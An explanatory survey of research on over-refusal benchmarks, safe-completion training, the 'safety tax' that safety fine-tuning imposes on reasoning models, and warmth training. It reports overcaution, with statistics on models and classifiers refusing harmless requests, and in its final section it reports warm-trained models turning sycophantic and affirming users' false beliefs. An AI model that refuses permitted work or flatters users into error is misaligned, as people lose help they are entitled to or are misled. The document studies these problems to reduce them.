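Benchmarks suit questions with short, checkable answers. Comparing scores from before and after training shows whether a skill has declined, but the scores don't separate wrong answers from refusals. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 biology questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 20. It scores 70%, but it might be able to answer as many as 90. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its tests for dangerous abilities, which gives an upper bound on what the model can do, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*.

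For longer replies, researchers often use blind pairwise preference. A reviewer sees two replies to the same prompt, in random order and without the models' names, and chooses the more helpful one. This can measure qualities that no answer key covers, such as clarity. But it only compares one model with another, and reviewers may be unable to notice some losses of ability. For example, reviewers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in most comparisons even though InstructGPT's reading scores had fallen.

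A preference for helpful replies can also favor dangerous ones. To avoid this, some studies rate helpfulness only among replies that a judge found safe. But the averages of two models can then cover different prompts. Suppose a model gives 90 safe replies with an average rating of 3.0 and 10 unsafe ones, which don't count. Retraining turns the 10 unsafe replies into safe ones rated 2.0 and changes nothing else. The average drops to 2.9, although no reply that was already safe has become less helpful.

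Over-refusal tests measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023), a widely used one, has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts, so a model cannot do well by answering everything. Llama 2, Meta's chat model at the time, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts when given its standard instructions.

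Writing such prompts by hand is slow. For *OR-Bench* (2024), Cui and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones that still sounded sensitive, and used other models to remove any that were still harmful. This gave them 80,000 prompts and a separate set of about 1,000 particularly hard ones. Models that rejected a larger share of harmful requests generally also rejected more of these harmless ones, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. This suggests that many developers had made their models safer by making them refuse more of everything that looked sensitive.

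These tests deliberately use unusual prompts, so their refusal rates are weak evidence of how often a model refuses in ordinary use. Many scorers also count any attempt at an answer as compliance, even one that is vague or full of warnings. People may disagree about which prompts are harmless.

### Refusal rates in recent system cards

Developers now publish such tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives the refusal rates that Anthropic measured on benign requests about sensitive subjects: 0.23% for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.13% for the older Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Opus 4.5 came mainly from questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

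Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model rarely refuses benign requests. In tests on security tasks, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use work (work that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic had earlier found that, in cybersecurity coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A low refusal rate on harmless requests is therefore hard to interpret without the rate on malicious ones.

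OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safety and helpfulness together. GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI also found fewer unnecessary or judgmental caveats. The test conversations came from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent normal traffic.

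These tests mostly examine the model without the classifiers that surround it in a product, which can also block harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that the two have identical weights, but Fable, the public version, has stricter classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts that these will block some harmless uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest pair.

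The two versions have identical weights, so damage from training can't explain any gap between them. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and attributes it to cybersecurity classifiers interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The model could do the tasks, but it did not always complete them for users of the public version.

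When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a weaker Claude model may answer instead, which complicates independent tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how two evaluators handled this. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered in Fable's place on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and included those answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published one score that included Opus's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported that Fable refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions. A model can refuse very few harmless requests in its developer's tests while the product built on it refuses nearly every question in a subject.

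### A dual-use request with three possible replies

An invented example shows what is lost, relative to the ideal distribution, when a model refuses. A user asks a technical question that could serve legitimate research or help someone cause harm. The base model gives hazardous detail 50% of the time, safe partial help 30% and a refusal 20%. The rule forbids only the hazardous detail.

| Reply | Base model | Ideal constrained distribution | Always refuses | Always gives partial help |
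|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe partial help | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Approximation error (nats) | | 0 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The acceptance rate is 0.5, so any model that always obeys the rule has an intrinsic distortion of 0.69 nats. The model that always refuses adds log(1/0.4) = 0.92 nats to this. It has a perfect safety score but never helps the user, whereas g would give partial help 60% of the time. The training causes all of that lost help, because the rule permits partial help.

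The model that always gives partial help is also log(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats from g, yet most users would prefer it to g, as they would the model that always gave the correct polite reply. A developer who wants as much help as the rule allows has to reward helpfulness as well.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI tested this approach in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier safety training handled dual-use requests badly. It taught a model to decide from the request whether to comply fully or refuse outright, which works for openly malicious requests, but either choice can be wrong for a dual-use one. In their example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered one question about igniting a fireworks compound but refused another that asked for the same information.

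Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply and has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from three kinds of example answers. It answers harmless requests directly. Where the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail. If it cannot help safely at all, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

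The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

r = h × s.

Here s is a safety score from 0 to 1, and h is a helpfulness score on the same scale. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it is. A reply can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by supporting the user's goals indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal well and offering a safer option.

In the dual-use example, suppose the hazardous reply has h = 1 and s = 0, partial help has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so training pushes the model toward partial help. Under a reward for correct refusal, partial help would have received no reward if the policy classed the request as one to refuse.

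One drawback of multiplying the scores is that a reply can partly make up for being less safe by being more helpful. A borderline reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 gets a reward of 0.63, slightly more than the fully safe partial answer. A strict pass-or-fail test b would prevent this trade because, unlike s, it allows no values between 0 and 1.

### The controlled comparison

For the main experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. The versions had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, and differed only in the method of safety training. The experiment is therefore far more informative about safety training than a comparison of base and aligned models. The researchers also compared o3, which had refusal training, with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, but those models differ in many other ways.

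The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies per prompt from each model. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded each reply as safe or unsafe. It then rated the safe replies from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full and clear answer).

On harmless prompts, safe-completion training left safety about the same and made replies slightly but significantly more helpful. On dual-use prompts, it improved safety and again slightly improved helpfulness. On malicious prompts, safety was similar overall, and the average helpfulness of safe replies rose by more than one point on the four-point scale.

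The large gain in the last result reflects better refusals and safe redirections, not more help for criminals. On this scale, a refusal that adds safety information gets a 2, and one that offers concrete and appropriate alternatives can get a 3. A model is therefore guaranteed some gain when it stops giving unexplained refusals. The smaller gains on harmless and dual-use prompts are better evidence of retained ability.

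The safe-completion version gave unsafe replies slightly more often than the refusal-trained version in only one category, malicious prompts about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor, because the safe-completion version's unsafe replies were generally less harmful.

The researchers looked separately at 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only sounded dangerous. The two versions were equally safe on these prompts, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point. In the comparison of released models, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

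To check the automatic grades, human reviewers compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which reply or seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison and training | Replies judged safe | Judged the more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
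| Released: o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| Released: GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion) | 90% | 56% |

Excluding ties, reviewers preferred the safe-completion version for helpfulness in 64% of the controlled comparisons. They also favored it when asked which reply better balanced helping and avoiding harm.

OpenAI had changed its policy on illicit behavior as well as its training method, so some of the added helpfulness might come from a more permissive rule. Under the old policy, a model refused any request that came too close to seeking advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether a reply would make harm materially easier to commit, so the model can give a general overview of how car thieves work but no practical instructions. Human reviewers who had never seen either policy still found the new replies at least as safe, which makes it unlikely that OpenAI gained helpfulness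 merely by tolerating more harm.

The experiment shows that much of the unhelpfulness of a refusal-trained assistant is avoidable. With the same architecture and amount of safety training, a different reward produced more helpful replies with hardly any loss of safety. All the prompts concerned sensitive subjects, so the experiment does not show whether the two methods affect unrelated skills differently, such as mathematics, where safety training can lower the scores of reasoning models.

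*ALTSTEER* (2026) applies the idea more cautiously. It adjusts the model's internal activity during generation so that refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests the model refuses. This would improve the worst refusals, but a user whose harmless request is wrongly refused would still not get an answer.

### Refusals that the rule intends

A developer can object that the rule is meant to produce some refusals. In the dual-use example, the model that always refuses lost helpfulness only because the rule allowed partial help. If the developer believes even partial help is too dangerous, refusal is the only acceptable reply and the same model is ideal.

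| What the rule permits | Acceptance rate | Intrinsic distortion (nats) | Approximation error of always refusing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Partial help and refusal | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Refusal only | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0 |

The model's total divergence from the base model is 1.61 nats in every row, and only the split between rule and training changes. An over-refusal rate also depends on the test b, because someone must first decide which requests are harmless. For example, OpenAI's policy requires a refusal when a user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information is general enough to be allowed otherwise. A test based only on the information would count that refusal as over-refusal.

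A developer may reply that the loss of help is intended, but that does not excuse refusing a question about stopping a computer program, which no sensible rule forbids. Under a strict rule, the user also goes without help whether or not the developer calls the loss intended. The developer can fairly say, however, that recovering that help would take a different rule rather than better training.

Anthropic changed its rule in this way in the summer of 2026, after its classifiers had blocked many harmless biology questions to Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company consulted experts, rewrote its description of forbidden and allowed content with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier to match. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this cut blocks by about 85%.

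The new rule still bars dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, even for researchers with good reasons. Some of them can get access through Anthropic's verification program, which lets vetted organizations use Mythos, the version of the same model with looser biology safeguards.

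## Safety training of reasoning models: why mathematics scores fall

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it much worse at mathematics, even though no safety rule forbids a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The loss can be severe in reasoning models, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes as language models that write out their thinking before the final answer without being prompted to.

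Almost every reply to a mathematics problem is harmless, so Z is close to 1 for these problems and the rule itself can lower scores only very slightly. Any substantial drop comes from approximation error.

### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave this loss its name. They worked with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on worked solutions. That training had raised average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also undone much of the chat model's safety training. The share of harmful replies to 1,000 dangerous questions rose from 16.7% to 60.4%.

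Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs to restore the refusals. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they compiled, each example has a harmful request, the fixed thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning that a DeepSeek-R1 model wrote.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | MATH-500 | Harmful replies |
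|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 40.8% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than the original chat model. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

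Huang and colleagues' results for two other 32B models suggest that the trade-off is less fixed. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score on GPQA, the graduate science test, by 8 points, yet its share of harmful replies rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost only 1 point, although its harmful replies also fell by less than those of s1.1-32B. Because SafeChain came from a closely related DeepSeek model, Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety examples lower a model's scores less when they resemble its own writing.

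### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this conjecture on the smaller s1.1-7B in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, using the datasets DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples with four to eight paragraphs of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, which often quotes a safety policy. R1-ACT has 959 examples in which the reasoning begins with a judgement of whether the request is harmful. The 859 examples with harmful requests all end with a fixed closing statement and an empty answer, while the 100 with harmless requests have full answers.

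Before training, the researchers asked s1.1-7B to rewrite each thought and each refusal in its own words. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens, or contained a phrase such as "let me rewrite", which showed the model commenting on the task, they kept the original text instead. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting data exactly as they would have on the original data.

Rewriting could help because supervised fine-tuning tends to change the weights more when the model would rarely write the training text itself, and the same weights produce its mathematics. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the training text. The push on a token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives it, so a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 gets a push of 0.99.

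The table shows average safety on three tests and average accuracy on four reasoning tests. Without safety training, s1.1-7B scored 38.3% on safety and 57.8% on reasoning.

| Dataset | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 96.3% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 98.1% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 98.4% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

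Rewriting recovered 77% of the lost accuracy for DirectRefusal and 58% for R1-ACT, but only 20% for STAR-1. A loss of 9 to 16 points remained in each case. On s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%. On the same model, rewriting also reduced safety on a set of jailbreak prompts from 91.6% to 82.0%.

### More safety examples, larger losses

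When Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. They then held the total at 600 and raised the share of rewritten examples from 0% to 100%, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

Both experiments include a model trained on 600 original examples, but it scored 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other. The paper does not explain this gap of nearly 13 points, but the gap is much smaller than the two effects of 40 and 37 points.

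In both experiments, the researchers also measured how similar the model's answers to MATH-500 problems were before and after training. Similarity fell and recovered with accuracy. They take this as evidence that a shift in the model's output distribution causes the loss of skill. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because a model that starts failing at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause. The rewriting experiment is more persuasive because the researchers changed the wording of the training data but kept the number of examples the same.

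### Ten examples switch the refusals on

If damage grows with the number of examples, a developer would want to use as few as possible. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples raised average safety from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. They argue that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

That fits the model's history, since the Qwen chat model behind s1.1-7B gave safe replies 82.8% of the time before its reasoning training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) offers a theory of why such behavior returns quickly. It splits the effect of each training step into a pull from the new examples and a resistance from the model's current behavior. In this theory, earlier safety training leaves a trace that strengthens the pull, even when later training has made the model look unsafe.

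Training on only ten examples made the model refuse many harmless requests. Before safety training, it refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process. After ten examples it refused 48% to 70% of them, depending on the dataset. With the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes the 100 harmless requests, it refused only 19%. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, so none showed the model when to answer.

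Xie and colleagues report no reasoning scores for the models trained on ten examples. They therefore did not show that training on so few examples preserves mathematical ability, although it may well do so.

### How far the scores can be trusted

In these tests, a model had 5,000 tokens for its thinking and answer combined, and it got no credit if it ran out before answering. This limit seems to have lowered scores even without safety training. Before that training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, while the chat model it came from scored 57.4%. Similarly, s1.1-32B without safety training solved 40.0% of the AIME problems (12) in the *Safety Tax* experiments but only 26.7% (8) here.

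A tight limit favors models that think briefly. If safety training shortened the thinking, the limit would have hidden some of the damage.

A low score may also reflect a failure to answer rather than lost skill. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would give about 10%, so it must often have given no usable answer. It may have learned to leave answers empty because 90% of its training examples had empty answers, or it may have refused or run out of tokens. The paper does not count refusals, missing answers and wrong answers separately.

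The judge model, GPT-4o-mini, adds some uncertainty, as automatic scoring did in the JSON experiments. But grading errors can hardly explain a fall on MATH-500 from 81.4% to 10.2%. The main result also holds without MMLU-Pro. On the other three tests, average accuracy was 67.4% before training, 20.9% after the original DirectRefusal data and 58.2% after the rewritten data.

The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. Both papers report training s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes, but the resulting models scored 48.8% on MATH-500 in one paper and 74.4% in the other. Safety scores also vary. The model trained on R1-ACT gave safe replies 98.4% of the time on three tests, but 40% of its replies were judged harmful on a fourth test, which used a different classifier.

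### Does the model simply learn to stop thinking?

DirectRefusal contains only one-sentence thoughts, so a model trained on it might skip the working in mathematics too. This would explain why s1.1-7B lost 39 points after training on DirectRefusal but only 17 after training on STAR-1, which contains long reasoning.

However, the rewritten thoughts are just as short. In one example, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." Training on these rewritten thoughts lowered the score by 9 points, so brevity alone probably explains at most 9 points of the fall. *ThinkSafe* tested brevity more directly by removing the reasoning from refusals while leaving it in the answers to harmless prompts. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1% in an 8B model and from 44.0% to 42.0% in a 0.6B model.

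Repetition may matter more than unfamiliar style. In the original DirectRefusal data, the model is trained on the same thought 5,000 times over five passes, and it could learn to open every reply that way. Rewriting the data reduces this repetition and also makes the text more familiar to the model. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a version paraphrased by another model, which would be just as varied but in an unfamiliar style, and Xie and colleagues did not test one.

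In *ThinkSafe*, two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, each wrote a set of safety examples, and the researchers trained each model on the other's set. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points to about 42%, well below the 53.8% scored by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the weaker reasoner. The mismatch between the two models therefore seems to have done harm beyond any effect of learning from a weaker reasoner.

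Training on unfamiliar text does not always lower reasoning accuracy. *ThinkSafe* measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token. For Qwen3-1.7B, the STAR-1 data had a perplexity of 7.35, compared with 1.55 for examples the model had written itself. Yet training on STAR-1 left the model's reasoning accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.0% compared with 64.9% before. This may be because *ThinkSafe* trained all its models with low-rank updates, which change the weights far less than the full fine-tuning used by Xie and colleagues.

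### Low-rank updates

In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes each original weight matrix W and trains only a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA.

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. With rank r = 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so training adjusts only 8,000 numbers, and the correction can act in only one direction. The constant α scales the correction.

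Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the original DirectRefusal data. Full fine-tuning made the models safe but lowered their reasoning scores. Rank-1 LoRA updates made them about as safe and kept their mathematics, science and programming scores close to their levels before safety training, though a few dropped slightly and some rose. In the 14B model, updating only the middle third of the layers was often enough.

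The data were the same in both conditions, one-sentence thoughts included. A developer can therefore avoid most of the loss without rewriting anything.

Their explanation is that refusing takes a simple change to the weights, while full fine-tuning makes a complicated one. They illustrate it with a linear model that already performs one task and then learns another. The inputs for the new task contain a little noise in the directions that the old task uses. Full training, run to the end, learns to ignore those directions and so erases the old skill. A low-rank update has no capacity to spare for this if its rank is just high enough for the new task. If the rank is higher than necessary, the damage to the old task is at most proportional to

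(excess rank) / (intrinsic dimension of the old task).

The intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. An excess of 4 does little harm to a skill spread over 100 directions but could destroy one spread over 4. Real training stops long before the limit this argument assumes, so the theory overestimates the damage from full fine-tuning.

The theory predicts that LoRA protects complex skills such as reasoning better than simple ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA gave no good balance between safety and instruction following in a small chat model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports a similar result for the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Safety fine-tuning lowered its instruction-following score from 67.3% to 57.1% with full fine-tuning and to 51.2% with LoRA.

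The idea that safety occupies a few separate directions in the weights is also disputed. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* tested it and concluded that safety does not. SafeLoRA relies on the same idea to keep a safe model safe while it learns a new task. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that SafeLoRA made Llama models safer but consistently less accurate, and made one Qwen model both less safe and less accurate. Rank-1 updates may still be a good choice for reasoning models, but perhaps only because they change the model so little.

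### Letting the model write its own refusals

*ThinkSafe* uses low-rank updates to train the model on its own filtered answers. The original model answers harmless prompts as usual. For harmful prompts, the researchers tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, which makes it reason its way to a refusal. They leave this instruction out of the training examples.

The instruction proved necessary, since training Qwen3-8B without it did not improve safety. For this comparison, the researchers sampled five replies to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A request that gets safe replies half the time passes this filter about 3% of the time, so most of the surviving requests were ones the model already handled well. The instruction also changes the relative odds among safe refusals, which moves the target away from g. For harmless prompts, the examples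 are sampled from g without the instruction.

The table compares three datasets on two models, all with low-rank updates.

| Model and training data | Harmful replies (HarmBench) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | Average reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 52.7% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| DirectRefusal | 38.5% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
| STAR-1 | 37.4% | 10.8% | 65.0% |
| ThinkSafe | 28.7% | 2.0% | 64.4% |
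| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, untrained | 52.3% | 0.4% | 67.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 32.4% | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| STAR-1 | 21.3% | 12.0% | 64.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 27.1% | 1.6% | 67.6% |

DirectRefusal hardly lowered Qwen3-1.7B's mathematics and science scores, but it made the model refuse more than 60% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A reasoning benchmark cannot detect this kind of approximation error. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured only reasoning and replies to harmful requests, so their models may also have refused many harmless prompts.

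ThinkSafe kept both abilities. However, the DeepSeek model was less safe after ThinkSafe than after STAR-1, and the method depends on the model having learned at some point what to refuse. ThinkSafe needs little training time. On Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning with a safety reward took 21.3 hours, seven times as long as ThinkSafe. It reached slightly higher reasoning accuracy (45.7% against 44.0%), but the resulting model was less safe.

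### Removing the conflicting part of each update

Gradient projection corrects each training step and leaves the safety data unchanged. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, giving the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* computes gradients on a few hundred examples of general skills and removes any part of the safety gradient that lies along them. In a model with two weights, suppose the general-skill gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−3, 4). A step against the safety gradient would raise the general-skill loss. Projection reduces the safety gradient to (0, 4), so the step leaves the general-skill loss unchanged to a first approximation.

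The researchers tested projection on chat models, not reasoning models. Supervised safety training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a test of refusing harmful requests from 44.8% to 90.5%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 64.3% to 57.3%. With projection, the model scored 87.4% on refusing harmful requests and 63.0% on following instructions. The more traditional remedy of mixing 10,000 general examples into the training took longer than projection and did worse on both tests. Projection mainly protects the skills that the developer includes in the reference examples. When those examples covered only truthfulness, factual recall recovered but instruction following did not.

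Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, apply a similar correction to reasoning models during reinforcement learning. Each training step mixes safety prompts with mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. If g_s is the safety gradient and g_r the reasoning gradient, the corrected safety gradient is

g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

The correction applies only when the two gradients conflict. In the two-weight example, (−3, 4) again becomes (0, 4), but a safety gradient of (3, 4) stays unchanged because that step would also help reasoning. The projection in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* would change both to (0, 4).

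For safety prompts, the model receives four rewards: for assessing the request's safety in its thinking, avoiding harmful content throughout, giving an answer consistent with the thinking, and offering useful advice alongside a refusal. Another language model assigns these rewards, although Sun and colleagues call them verifiable. Only the mathematics and programming rewards come from mechanical checks like those Lean performs on proofs.

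They report better safety and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of general reasoning, in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, and say that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. That claim is hard to assess for two reasons. They define the tax as the drop in reasoning score from the original model, or zero if there is no drop, but their training includes mathematics, so gains from the mathematics could cancel a loss from the safety training. The method also begins with ordinary fine-tuning on safety reasoning written by a stronger model, the kind of data Xie and colleagues blame for the tax. The gradient correction comes only afterwards, so later training would have to repair any damage from this first stage.

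### Is the trade-off fundamental?

These remedies suggest that most of the tax is avoidable. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, seem to argue the opposite, with proofs. They consider a developer who starts with a safe model and fine-tunes it for a task. To keep it safe, the developer adds a penalty of strength λ for doing badly on a set of safety examples. They prove that the resulting loss of capability, measured in nats on the task data, is at most

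λ Σ D(x) KL(s(x)||t(x)).

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets. D(x) is the prompt's frequency in the safety data, and s(x) and t(x) are the distributions of replies to it in the safety data and the task data. If shared prompts make up 10% of the safety data, the replies to them differ by 2 nats, and λ is 0.5, then the loss is at most 0.1 nats. If the datasets share no prompts, the loss is zero however strong the penalty is.

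Competition mathematics problems do not overlap with requests for help with crimes, so the theorem predicts no safety tax on them. The large losses in reasoning models must therefore come from something the theorem's assumptions leave out.

The theorem assumes that the model can learn the target replies in each dataset. Its proof requires a single set of weights that gives the task replies on task prompts and the safety replies on all other prompts, and it assumes that training finds the best solution. The theorem therefore does not account for interference between skills that share weights, which LoRA and gradient projection aim to reduce.

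When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal, the training objective contained only refusals. Under that objective, a model that refuses harmful requests but fails at mathematics scores as well as one that refuses them and still solves every problem. Which of the two a developer gets depends on how training changes the weights. Adding ordinary tasks to the objective penalizes a model for getting worse at them. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT with pretraining text, and Sun and colleagues do it with mathematics.

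Chen and colleagues' experiments support the role of overlap but give little evidence about refusals, because their stand-in for safety data was Orca, a collection of general instructions and answers. Fine-tuning on programming tasks, which have little in common with Orca's prompts, led to the smallest loss of capability, while a dataset with prompts similar to Orca's led to a larger loss.

The trade-off arises from training data that give conflicting replies to the same prompts. Sometimes the safety rule makes the conflict unavoidable. If a chemistry course includes a question about how to make a nerve agent and the rule forbids answering it, no training method can produce a model that both answers the question and follows the rule. In other cases the conflict comes only from errors in the data, such as refusals of harmless questions in a safety dataset, and the developer can remove it by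 correcting those examples.

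## Training for warmth: whether a friendlier tone makes answers less accurate

A safety constraint rules out almost no answers to a mathematics problem, but a requirement to be warm affects replies on every subject. A model that usually states facts in a neutral tone has to change even its correct answers. Many developers want this warmth. Companion apps such as Replika depend on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic also train their general assistants to be warm or empathetic.

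In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) report that five models made more factual errors after training to sound warmer. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reply that the training conversations caused most of the increase in errors, whatever their tone. If they are right, training on better conversations would let a model be both warm and accurate.

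### The Oxford experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute started with a public collection of conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They sampled equally from six kinds of exchange, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals, for a total of 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close and supportive friend, under instructions to keep the facts and meaning the same. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check whether it had done so.

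They then fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the warm replies. To track warmth, they used a metric called SocioT Warmth, which uses the small language model GPT-2 to compare a reply's probability after an opening such as "My friend said" with its probability after one such as "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then leveled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found these models' replies warmer than the original models'.

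The models answered questions in free text, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions (MedQA), 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation (Disinfo) and 4.9 on trivia (TriviaQA). The average rise was 7.4 points, a relative increase of about 60%.

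The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages. Only some models showed a rise that large, mostly when the user's message also contained an emotional remark or a false belief.

A statement from the University of Oxford, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, illustrates the errors with a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the user and gave the date of Hitler's suicide in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore the mystery together and suggested that declassified documents supported the claim that he escaped.

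### Sad users and false beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the questions with a personal remark added. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

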